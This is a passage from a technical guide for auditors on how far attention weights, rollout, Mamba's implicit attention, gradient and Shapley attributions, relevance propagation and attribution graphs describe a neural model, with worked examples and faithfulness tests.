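| Isolated words, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Isolated words, own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Isolated words, weights from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
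| Isolated words, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the recurrent model's weights than with the weights it learned itself, and usually much worse with the adversary's weights, so the learned attention was not arbitrary. However, on all four data sets, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained adversaries that predicted as well as the original model with clearly different attention, although the differences were smaller than in the text-by-text search.

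The two papers disagree less about the facts than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can provide a plausible explanation, but that their trained adversaries are a reason for caution if someone wants the one faithful account of how a model reached its output. An audit usually needs that faithful account. It also has to allow for a developer who wants the attention to look good, and the adversaries show that attention can be trained to do so. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), a review of the debate, mentions a separate method designed to produce deceptive attention weights. It questions the use of attention as an explanation when other methods measure the importance of inputs directly.

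Later experiments showed that the result is less general. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) found that adversaries were harder to train against models that also had to predict hidden words from their context, with one exception in the diabetes data. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) could not produce different attention through adversarial training for question answering or inference. Binary classification is the easiest case for an adversary because the model outputs only one number.

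### Recent comparisons with gradients

In studies from 2026, neither attention nor gradients consistently performs better. *ICE* (2026) tested how faithful each method's explanations were by intervening on the inputs of seven language models in six languages. Gradients scored 73.4% and attention 59.6% for one model in French, but attention scored slightly higher for another model in German, at 82.7% against 80.4%. An auditor therefore can't assume that a result for one model holds for another, or even for the same model in another language.

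*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examined whether open language models can stand in for closed ones. Different models had very similar attention, but removing the same words affected their outputs differently. Similar attention patterns are therefore poor evidence that two models work the same way.

Other comparisons measure agreement with human judgment instead of faithfulness. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) tested whether 12 existing methods and a new one highlight the words that people consider important to a BERT classifier's decision. For sentiment, raw attention had an F1 score of 0.327, compared with 0.287 for integrated gradients, a widely used gradient method, and 0.258 for a random choice of words. For hate speech, raw attention scored 0.362 and the best gradient method 0.396. For grammatical errors, all 12 existing methods scored below random choice (0.387). The new method, a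 small network that learns from annotated texts how to turn attention patterns into importance scores, reached 0.468. A high score means that people would find the explanation convincing, but it is not evidence that the model used those words.

*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) used the weights from each attribution method to guide the attention of a smaller student model. Attention weights improved the student's translations more than the weights from most gradient methods did. But they were also the easiest for a transformer to reproduce, and how easily a method's weights could be reproduced correlated closely with how much they improved the student. The advantage of attention weights may therefore come from their format rather than from describing the original model better.

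Some newer methods combine attention with gradients. Grad-ELLM, from *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), uses attention to weight the tokens and gradients to weight the entries of the hidden states.

### Following attention through the layers

In the later layers, a head attends to hidden states that already mix information from many words. A large weight on the fifth position is then not necessarily a large weight on the fifth word. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. It averages the heads in each layer and gives half of the total weight to the residual connection:

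A = 0.5 × attention + 0.5 × identity

The identity matrix stands for each position keeping its own hidden state. Multiplying the matrices A of all the layers gives the rollout. This is the same as multiplying the weights along each path from a word to an output position and adding up the products (*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, 2022).

In an example with two words and two layers, position 1 in the first layer gives weights of 0.2 and 0.8 to the two positions, and position 2 gives 0.4 and 0.6. Including the residual connection changes these to 0.6 and 0.4 for position 1, and 0.2 and 0.8 for position 2. In the second layer, position 1 gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1, which become 0.95 and 0.05. The second word can reach position 1 by two paths, with weights of 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38 and 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. Its rollout weight is their sum, 0.42, compared with 0.1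 from the last layer's attention alone.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a blank and measured the change in the output. The last layer's raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes, and rollout had 0.71. On a larger sentiment model, they compared the weights with gradients instead and found almost no correlation for raw attention (0.09) or rollout (0.13).

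Rollout ignores the values, so it does not distinguish a position that supplies a lot of information from one that supplies nothing or one that pushes the output in the opposite direction. It also ignores the feed-forward networks and the rescaling of hidden states between steps. It assumes an equal split between attention and the residual connection, but the actual proportions vary. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of the attention pathway, not of how the hidden states evolve.

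In models that generate text, rollout is also biased toward the first position. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the first position keeps all the weight that reaches it. If the second position splits its attention equally between the two, it keeps 75% of its own weight in each layer. After 12 layers, it has only 3% left and the first position has 97%, whatever the words are. Abnar and Zuidema warn of this bias and recommend correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to before applying rollout.

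Results also depend on how the attention weights are summarized. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, the average and the maximum of the weights were fairly similar, but rollout was almost unrelated to either, with a squared correlation of at most 0.054. In a report, "attention scores" alone could refer to any of the three.

### Implicit attention in state-space models

Some language models have no attention heads. Mamba, the best-known state-space model, reads a text in order and keeps a running memory, the state. At each position t, the layer updates the state h with the input x and produces an output y:

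hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ and yₜ = Cₜhₜ

A controls how much of the old state remains, B how much of the new input enters, and C how the layer reads the state. The layer computes all three from the text.

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, obtain attention-like weights by substituting each state into the next. With an initial state of zero, the third output is

y₃ = C₃A₃A₂B₁x₁ + C₃A₃B₂x₂ + C₃B₃x₃

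The factor in front of each input is its weight. If B and C are always 1, A₂ is 0.5 and A₃ is 0.9, the weights are 0.45, 0.9 and 1. The weights reproduce the layer's output exactly, but they do not sum to 1 and can be negative. They apply only to the current text, because changing a word also changes A, B and C.

A Mamba layer has far more attention patterns than a transformer layer because it computes one for every channel, meaning every entry of the hidden state. A small Mamba model for images has 384 channels per layer, while a comparable transformer has three heads. Each channel's weights are a sum over the entries of its recurrent state. Ali and colleagues average the weights over the channels and then apply rollout. Positive and negative weights can cancel in this average, so an auditor should check how widely the channels differ.

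The formula covers only the core of the layer, but Mamba also applies a short filter to the input and a gate that scales the result. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) includes these steps and extends the method to two other architectures, RWKV and Griffin, though it leaves out the biases. Its plots show absolute values for comparison with transformers, so they hide whether a weight is positive or negative. Researchers already use implicit attention in applications such as the Mamba-based model in *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA* (2025), which evaluates how proteins bind to each other.

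### What an auditor may report

An attention weight is an exact record of one step in the computation, and an auditor can report it as such. Any broader statement needs a correction or an additional test:

| Statement | What to compute | What to include in the report |
|---|---|---|
| "This head gave 60% of its weight to this position" | Raw attention weight | Layer, head and position |
| "This position supplied most of the head's output" | Attention weight × value | Contributions of all positions, including negative ones |
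| "Only this pattern could have given the head's output" | Number of independent rows of T, with a column of ones added | Text length and, if the pattern isn't unique, the effective or efficient attention next to the raw weights |
| "Attention connects this word to the output" | Rollout | How the heads were combined, the share given to the residual connection and any correction for position |
| "The model gave this answer because of this word" | Change in the output when the word changes | The replacement used, with attention only as supporting material |

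For the last statement, the auditor should not rely only on the attention map to choose which words to test, because a word that gets little attention in the last layer may have affected the computation in an earlier one. Testing some randomly chosen words as well shows whether the highlighted words matter more than the rest. If they don't, the auditor should not report the attention map as an explanation of the answer.

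## Recovering the effective weights of inputs

An attention weight describes only one averaging step inside a transformer, so an auditor has to follow an input through the whole network to find out how much it contributes to the final output. The answer is exact for networks whose only nonlinear function is max(0, ·), because such a network is linear as long as no node switches on or off.

### Exact weights in networks built from linear pieces

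Take a network with two inputs and two hidden nodes:

f = 2 × max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) − max(0, x₁ − x₂)

Call the hidden nodes the sum node and the difference node. At the input (2, 1), the sum node has the value 2 and the difference node has the value 1, so the output is 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. Both nodes are on, which means that the two max functions change nothing and can go:

f = 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − (x₁ − x₂) = x₁ + 3x₂ − 2

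The local weights are therefore 1 and 3, with a constant of −2. At (1, 2), the difference node is off and only the sum node's part remains, which gives weights of 2 and 2. The two nodes divide all possible inputs into four regions, each with its own weights:

| Nodes that are on | Weight of x₁ | Weight of x₂ | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Sum node only | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Difference node only | −1 | 1 | 0 |
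| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same procedure works at any depth. The auditor runs the input through the network, notes which nodes are on, replaces the rest with zeros and multiplies the layers' matrices together. Software that computes the gradient of the output with respect to the input returns the same numbers.

Inside a region, these weights are unique, because two networks with the same outputs have the same slopes even if their parameters differ. The weights also predict the effects of interventions exactly, up to the border of the region. Raising x₂ from 1 to 1.5 raises the output by 1.5, as the weight of 3 implies. Raising it from 1 to 3 raises the output by 5 instead of 6, because the difference node switches off at x₂ = 2. An auditor who reports local weights should also report how far each input can move before the weights change. In a network with thousands of nodes, that distance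 can be very short.

### Three ways to divide an output

A local weight is a slope, but many readers want to know how much each input contributed to the output. Three common methods for calculating this give different results even on this small network.

**Gradient times input** multiplies each local weight by the input's value. At (2, 1), the contributions are 1 × 2 = 2 and 3 × 1 = 3. They add up to 5, and adding the constant of −2 gives the output, 3. A network of this kind without biases has no constant, so the contributions add up exactly to the output.

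**Integrated gradients** needs a baseline input for comparison. It moves all inputs together in a straight line from the baseline to their actual values, averages each input's local weight along the way, and multiplies that average by the change in that input. From (0, 0) to (2, 1), the difference node is on throughout, and the sum node switches on a third of the way along. The local weights are −1 and 1 for the first third and 1 and 3 for the rest, so they average 1/3 and 7/3. The contributions are 2 × 1/3 = 0.67 and 1 × 7/3 = 2.33.

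An input's **Shapley value**, a concept from game theory, is the average effect of switching that input from its baseline to its actual value, taken over all possible orders of switching the inputs one at a time. Here f(0, 0), f(2, 0) and f(0, 1) are all 0, and f(2, 1) is 3. The input switched last gets the whole 3, so each gets 1.5 on average.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
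| Local weight | 1 | 3 | | How fast does the output move if this input changes slightly? |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 3 | 5 | How large is this input's term in the local linear formula? |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 2.33 | 3 | How much did this input add while all inputs moved together from the baseline? |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | How much does switching this input on add, averaged over all orders? |
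| Reset to zero | 3 | 3 | 6 | How far does the output fall if only this input returns to the baseline? |

All of these numbers are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. The local weights show which input to change slightly to raise the output, which here is x₂. The last row shows that the output of 3 needed both inputs, because losing either one reduces it to 0.

On a linear function, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give each input's weight times its distance from the baseline, and so does gradient times input if the baseline is zero. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) proves a more general result for methods with three properties: the contributions add up to the output minus the baseline output, an input that the model ignores gets zero, and the contributions for a sum of models are the sums of the contributions for each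 model. On a smooth function, every such method gives the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If small changes to the model cause only small changes to the contributions, the function's curvature limits the remainder. Agreement between two such methods is therefore only weak evidence for either, since they may agree just because the model is nearly linear there.

The methods often disagree on real models. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

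### The choice of baseline

With a baseline of (1, 1) instead of (0, 0), the baseline output is 2, which leaves a difference of 1 to divide between the inputs. Because x₂ already equals its baseline value, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give it 0 and give the whole difference to x₁. This reverses the ranking from integrated gradients, although the model and the input are unchanged. Raising x₂ by 0.1 would still raise the output by 0.3, even though its contribution is now 0.

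Choosing a baseline means choosing which question to ask. A refused loan applicant can reasonably be compared with the average applicant or with a typical accepted applicant, and the two comparisons can single out different variables. Software often uses an all-zero baseline, but zero isn't a sensible value for many variables, such as a person's age.

The baseline can also be a whole data set, and the method then averages over its cases. To compute Shapley values this way, one must decide what it means for an input to be absent. Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, but x₂ always equals x₁ in the data, and both are 0 or 1 equally often. For the input (1, 1), the output is 0.5 above average. The interventional version fills in absent inputs from randomly chosen cases, regardless of the inputs already present, and gives x₁ the full 0.5 and x₂ nothing. The conditional version fills them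 in only from cases that match the inputs already present. Since x₂ then determines x₁, each input gets 0.25.

If the auditor asks what the model uses, the conditional answer is misleading, because changing x₂ has no effect on the output. But the interventional version tests the model on combinations such as (1, 0), which never occur in the data, and a network can behave strangely there. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent. If a report lists "Shapley values" without naming the version and the baseline, readers can interpret the numbers in several ways.

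### What the impossibility results prove

Suppose two models, g = x and h = 3x − 4 × max(0, x − 0.5), each have a single input x. Both output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. With a baseline of 0, any method whose contributions add up to the change in output must give the input a contribution of 1 in both models at x = 1. But a small increase in x from 1 raises the output of g and lowers the output of h, so we can't tell from the contribution which way the output will move.

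Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues show that this problem is general (*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, 2022). Their theorem covers methods, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values, that are complete (the contributions add up to the output minus the average baseline output) and linear (if the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's contribution comes from its own function). For any behaviour near the input and any value of the contribution, a rich enough class of models contains a model with that behaviour and that contribution. The proof fixes the model near the input and changes it further away, towards the baseline, until the contribution has the desired value.

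Therefore, no rule that uses these contributions to infer local behaviour, such as whether the output rises with this input, is reliable for every model in the class. In the worst case, the rule detects the behaviour no more often than it falsely reports it, which is no better than guessing. The gradient doesn't have this weakness for small enough changes, because it depends only on the model's behaviour at the input.

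This is a worst-case result, so it may not hold for the particular trained network an auditor has. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested networks trained on eight ordinary data sets. They moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the contributions predicted the direction and size of the effect. Integrated gradients and Shapley values performed close to chance. Gradients and two other local methods could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method performed close to chance.

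They recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. In the two-node network, f(2.1, 1) = 3.1 and f(2, 1.1) = 3.3, so two extra queries recover the local weights of 1 and 3 without any attribution method.

Both of the methods that the theorem is about satisfy completeness and linearity. Later papers sometimes misstate the theorem. For example, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe it as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist.

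Caraker and colleagues prove a separate result about retraining. Suppose two inputs are almost copies of each other. One training run may produce a model that relies on the first and another run a model that relies on the second, with equal accuracy. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to reverse between the runs. A ranking that stays the same has to be wrong about one of them. The only way out is to declare a tie, which gives up on ranking every input. (They call a ranking of all inputs "complete", which has nothing to do with contributions adding up.)

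They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. To fix this, they average the contributions over at least 25 retrained models, which reduces reversals to below 1%, and they report interchangeable inputs as tied. The deployed model may rely more on income than on the debt ratio, but an auditor needs the retrained models to claim that income matters more for predicting default, since training with another random seed might have reversed the order.

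### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and passes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Each node divides its share of the score among the nodes that fed it, in proportion to what each one supplied. The shares in every layer add up to the output score, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains.

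In the two-node network at (2, 1), the output of 3 consists of 4 from the sum node and −1 from the difference node. The sum node received 2 from x₁, 1 from x₂ and −1 from its bias, so it passes back 4, 2 and −2. The difference node received 2 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, so it passes back −2 and 1. The totals are 2 for x₁, 3 for x₂ and −2 for the bias, the same as gradient times input.

Some versions of the rule leave out the bias and divide everything among the inputs. The sum node's 4 then splits into 2.67 and 1.33, and the totals become 0.67 and 2.33. These totals match those from integrated gradients, as they do for networks with one hidden layer and no positive biases. An auditor therefore needs to know how the software treats biases.

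Transformers are harder because attention multiplies two things that both depend on the input, the attention weights and the values. One variant, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance back through the values, so the words that determined where a head attends get no credit for doing so. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) proposes assigning half the relevance to the attention weights and half to the values, then passing the first half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. This takes about as long as a single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to get a gradient. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) implements relevance propagation for forecasting models as the input times a gradient computed with altered rules.

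Splitting a product's relevance in half between its two factors makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The factors receive 6, 6 and 12 if the program multiplies 2 and 3 first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies 3 and 4 first. The function is the same in both cases, and setting any factor to zero removes the whole 24. You, Zeng and colleagues also built two image classifiers with the same weights and outputs but a different order of multiplication in a simplified attention layer. Their relevance scores had a correlation of only 0.79.

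They also compared several methods with the effect of masking one word at a time in BERT models that classify film reviews. The table shows the average correlation:

| Method | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

CP-LRP did best on the shorter texts even though it ignores how the model computes its attention weights. You et al. attribute much of AttnLRP's error to the softmax step, where a linear approximation misses the large effect of removing a whole word. Masking is also imperfect because it gives the model unfamiliar texts, but a correlation of 0.26 on full reviews is too low for an auditor to replace the masking test with any of these scores.

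### A language model as a linear map for one input

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, writes a language model's whole computation on one text as a linear formula, even though modern language models don't consist of linear pieces. Their activation functions are curved, their normalization steps divide by a quantity that depends on the input, and their attention uses softmax.

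The method uses the fact that each nonlinear step is a product in which one factor is linear in the input. Normalization is the hidden state times a scaling factor. An attention head's output is the attention weights times the values. The activation function Swish is x times a sigmoid of x. Golden runs the text through the model, freezes the nonlinear factor of each product at the value it took and computes the gradient of what remains. Many open models have no biases, so no constant is left over, and the output is

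y = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + Jₖxₖ

Each x is the list of numbers that represents one token, and each J is a matrix of weights for that token. The formula reproduced the model's output vector with a relative error of about one in a million at 32-bit precision and about one in a thousand at 16-bit. Golden showed this for six model families, with models of up to 70 billion parameters.

Each token's matrix is large, with 3,072 rows and columns, or about 9.4 million weights, in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. To get one contribution per token, an auditor can multiply each matrix by its token's representation and take the inner product of the result with the output direction of the predicted word. Golden instead looks for the few directions that dominate each matrix and finds the words closest to them. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", these words included "bridge" and "Marin" on the input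 side and "most", which the model predicted, on the output side.

Such a near-perfect match shows only that the weighted inputs add up to the output. For example, Swish alone at x = 2 multiplies x by a sigmoid of 0.88 and outputs 1.76. Freezing the sigmoid gives the formula 0.88 × x, which reproduces that output exactly. If x rises to 2.1, the formula predicts an increase of 0.09, but the actual increase is 0.11 because the sigmoid also rises. Golden states that the map holds only at the exact input for which it was computed, and that the matrices are very different a short distance away.

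The weights also depend on which factor the analyst freezes. In the product x₁ × x₂ with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the factor that isn't frozen gets the whole 6, and either choice reproduces the product exactly. Golden freezes the attention weights, as CP-LRP does, so a word that mattered only by directing attention elsewhere gets no weight.

### Attribution graphs

Weights on words leave out the steps between input and output. An attribution graph includes these steps, with a node for each input, internal feature and output, and an edge for each contribution from one node to the next. In the two-node network at the input (2, 1), the edge from the sum node to the output has a value of 4, and the edge from the difference node has a value of −1.

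The nodes of a language model rarely have a clear meaning, so the graph needs units that are easier to interpret. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), of the AI company Anthropic, describe the standard method in *Circuit Tracing*. They train a transcoder, a substitute for the model's feed-forward networks that has far more features than the original has nodes but uses only a few at a time. For a given text, they hold the attention weights and normalization factors fixed, much as Golden does. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features and the words.

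The transcoder doesn't reproduce the original exactly, so the graph also has error nodes, which supply the difference. If a transcoder gave the sum node a value of 1.5 instead of 2, an error node would add the remaining 0.5. The output would still be 3, but 1 of that 3 would come from the error node, which nobody can trace back to the inputs.

The original graphs freeze the attention weights, so they show what information a head moved but not why it attended where it did. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains this by breaking down the head's attention score. If the query and key are each sums of features, the score for two positions is a sum of products, one for each pair of features across the two positions. With two features at each position, there are four products, and the largest shows which pair contributed most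 to the score. This explains the score before softmax, but not the resulting attention weight.

A large share of the computation remains unexplained. Without the error nodes, the best substitute model in *Circuit Tracing* chose the same next word as the original about half the time. Lindsey and colleagues report in a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), that attribution graphs of one of Anthropic's commercial models gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An auditor who presents an attribution graph should therefore state how much of the output passes through error nodes and how many prompts produced no usable graph.

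Researchers also assign weights to a model's internal components without building a substitute model. They estimate how the output would change if a component's activity were replaced with its activity on a different text. These estimates usually rely on gradients, which become noisy in very large models. *RelP* (2025) uses relevance propagation instead.

### From a network to an explicit formula

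Naviglio and Lillo (2026), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Price—Trade Dynamics*, instead use input contributions to design a model with a dozen parameters. They train a network, look for a pattern in its contributions and write that pattern down as the new model.

Their data are trades in ten US stocks in June 2024. For each trade, they predict the next return (the relative change in price) and the next signed volume, which is positive if a buyer initiated the trade and negative if a seller did. The inputs are the returns and signed volumes of the previous 20 trades, 40 numbers in all. The network has three hidden layers with 64, 64 and 32 nodes, and about 8,900 parameters in total. The benchmark is a linear regression on the same 40 inputs. They train all models on the first half of the sample and use them to predict the second half.

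Computing exact Shapley values for 40 inputs would require evaluating about a trillion combinations, so Naviglio and Lillo use a standard approximation, with a sample of the data as the baseline. In the linear benchmark, each input's contribution plotted against its value is a straight line, so any departure from a straight line in the network's contributions reflects something the linear model cannot represent.

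The most recent trade dominated the contributions. Its signed volume pushed both predictions in the direction of the trade, and the effect levelled off for large trades. The latest return's contribution reinforced that direction if the trade had not moved the price and opposed it if the price had moved.

Before relying on these patterns, Naviglio and Lillo grouped the real data by the latest return and volume and averaged what happened next. The averages had broadly the same shape as the network's predictions, although for five of the stocks the network exaggerated some asymmetries. This check matters because contributions describe the network, which may have learned patterns that aren't in the market.

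They then wrote the pattern as a formula. With v as the latest signed volume and r as the latest return, the prediction for the next return is

α + A tanh(βv) + sign(v) × [C − D tanh(λ|r|)]

The function tanh rises steeply around zero and levels off at −1 and 1. The first tanh term is the direct effect of volume. If D is greater than C, the bracket is positive when the price has barely moved and negative after a larger move. For example, with C = 1, D = 2 and λ = 1, it changes sign at |r| = 0.55. A second equation of the same form predicts the next volume, and the two equations have 12 parameters in total. An extended version applies the same shapes to all 20 past trades, with weights that shrink at a constant rate, and has 16 parameters.

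The table shows the percentage of variance each model explained in the second half of the sample, averaged over five stocks per group. In large-tick stocks, the gap between buying and selling prices is usually close to the smallest step the exchange allows.

| Prediction | Linear benchmark | Network | Formula, latest trade | Formula, 20 trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return, large-tick stocks | 6.1 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
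| Return, small-tick stocks | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Volume, large-tick stocks | 2.7 | 2.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Volume, small-tick stocks | 9.7 | 11.6 | 11.8 | 13.2 |

The formula based on the latest trade alone predicted returns better than the network for seven of the ten stocks. The network did better for Intel (12.2% against 10.7%), Apple (9.5% against 8.6%) and Tesla (9.1% against 8.3%). For volumes, the extended formula beat the network on every stock.

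The accuracy comparison doesn't include a network given only the latest trade, so some of the formula's advantage may come from ignoring 19 noisy past trades. The contributions also cover only the network's inputs. When the network predicted the return, those inputs didn't include the current trade, whose unexpected part accounted for another 16 to 18% of the variance that the network left unexplained.

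A forecaster can use the formula, whose weights are explicit, instead of the network. An auditor can't treat the formula as a description of the network, because a model that predicts the market better than the network must sometimes disagree with it. An audit would need to measure how closely the formula reproduces the network's predictions, but Naviglio and Lillo compare only the general shape of the two models' responses. For Intel, the network is more accurate than the formula, which suggests that the network uses something the formula leaves out.

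## Testing whether recovered weights describe the model

An auditor can run the tests below in order of how much compute they need. The first needs only the weights and the model's output, while the later ones can take hundreds of training runs. Failures in the early tests often come from a software error or a bad setting, which the auditor should fix before retraining.

### Check the sum

The auditor adds up the contributions, plus any constant or initial prediction that the method does not include in them, and compares the total with the model's output. If the method uses a baseline, the total should equal the model's output minus its output on the baseline. A gap can reveal missing terms, coding errors and numerical approximations.

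Integrated gradients often has such a gap because software averages the local weights at a limited number of points between the baseline and the input. In the two-node network from the previous section, the exact contributions at (2, 1) are 0.67 and 2.33, which add up to 3. With only two points, halfway and at the end, the sum node is on at both, and the contributions come out as 2 and 3, a total of 5. Ten evenly spaced points give 0.8 and 2.4, a total of 3.2.

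Computing gradients at more points between the baseline and the input doesn't always close the gap between the summed attributions and the change in output. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) applied integrated gradients to a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. The model switches subnetworks between the baseline and the input, causing jumps in the output that the gradients don't capture. The median gap was 56% of the change in output with 20 points, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Holding the choice of subnetworks fixed reduced it to 37% with 50 points and 17% with 200.

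The contributions were still useful. For 91% of the generated tokens, deleting tokens in order of their contribution affected the output more than deleting them in random order. This advantage was only weakly related to the size of the gap (rank correlation −0.26). Sarpong and Commey also say that methods whose contributions are designed to add up pass the check trivially. The auditor should therefore report a gap but not reject the weights on that basis alone.

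The auditor also has to specify which quantity the contributions add up to. For a language model, it could be a token's raw score (the logit), its probability or the logarithm of its probability. When Nguyen ranked the prompt's tokens for each of the three, the correlations between the rankings were only 0.47 to 0.62.

### Randomise the parameters

If recovered weights describe what a model has learned, they should change when that learning is destroyed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test that replaces the trained parameters with random ones and recomputes the recovered weights. The tester can randomise the whole network at once, randomise its layers one after another, or randomise one layer and leave the others intact. A related test trains a new model on shuffled labels and compares its recovered weights with those of the original model.

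According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), two methods for images, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, do not depend on the model's parameters or the training data. Ranking training texts by keyword search would also fail to describe the model, because the search never uses it.

Passing a parameter-randomization test is weak evidence that recovered weights describe the model. For the function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, a faulty program that swapped the two weights would still pass, because its results would change with the parameters. Noise can also produce a pass. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), the rank correlation between integrated gradients' original and new weights fell to almost zero once the last layer was randomized. The paper suggests that random parameters make the network's function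 less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients.

Failing the test isn't conclusive either, because the result depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. An auditor should therefore run the test on the kind of input they are investigating.

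### Delete or alter highly weighted inputs

Deletion tests remove the inputs with the largest weights and measure how much the output changes. If the weights describe the model, removing these inputs should change the output more than removing the same number of random inputs (comprehensiveness), and keeping only these inputs should preserve the output better than keeping random ones (sufficiency). These tests can detect weights that are unrelated to the model's behaviour. They can miss redundant inputs, just as deleting one training case at a time misses duplicates, so the auditor should also delete groups of inputs.

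A more serious problem is that the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data. Suppose two inputs were always equal in training, either both 0 or both 1, and the network computes

f = x₁ + 5 × max(0, x₂ − x₁)

The second term was zero for every training case, so training never corrected it. At (1, 1), the output is 1. Setting x₁ to 0 raises it to 5, which suggests that x₁ lowers the output. But on all the data the network was built for, the output equals x₁. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* therefore accepts only interventions that training prepared the model for.

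The result of a faithfulness test can depend on how it removes words. *ICE* compared deleting words with replacing them with other text, and found that an explanation's apparent faithfulness differed by up to 44 percentage points. In 18 of 56 English set-ups that deleted words, the explanations did worse than randomly chosen words.

Softer tests are meant to avoid unnatural inputs by removing words at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores. In the sufficiency version, a word with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying. Otherwise, the test sets its embedding (the list of numbers that represents it) to zero. The test then measures how close the model's prediction stays to the original. However, if a method gives every word a high score, the test keeps most of the text, so the method does well even if its ranking is wrong.

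Huang and Chan demonstrated this problem in January 2026 in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. These are some of their results for film reviews and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters:

| Source of the scores | Average number of words kept | Uncorrected sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
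| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM, their own method | 62 | 0.138 |

Random numbers beat every established method in this comparison. Huang and Chan corrected for this by raising all of a method's scores for a text to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of words on average. For example, taking square roots changes scores of 0.81 and 0.25 to 0.9 and 0.5, which raises the average share of words kept from 53% to 70%. They repeated the test for shares from 5% to 95% on five data sets and two models, and averaged the results over the shares.

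After the correction, random scores had the lowest sufficiency for both models, at 0.427 and 0.365, while the best methods reached 0.505 and 0.467. The comprehensiveness results were less reassuring. For one model, random scores reached 0.779, ahead of raw attention at 0.768 but behind Grad-ELLM at 0.919. For the other, random scores reached 0.499, close to the best method's 0.520.

Most methods beat random scores only when the share was above half. Huang and Chan don't know whether this is because the models need more context or because the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order. They also acknowledge that setting embeddings to zero still produces unnatural inputs. An auditor who uses deletion tests should therefore remove words in at least two different ways and always compare the results with those from removing the same number of words at random.

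### Change the training data and retrain

To test weights on past cases, the auditor changes the training data, retrains the model and compares the new output with what the weights predict. The change has to match the type of weight, so the auditor alters a past outcome to test observation weights and removes a case to test influence estimates.

The standard score for influence estimates is the linear datamodeling score, a rank correlation. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) describes the procedure:

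1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Train the model on each subset with several random seeds and average the outputs for the query.
3. For each subset, add up the influence scores of the cases in it.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between these sums and the averaged outputs, then average it over many queries.

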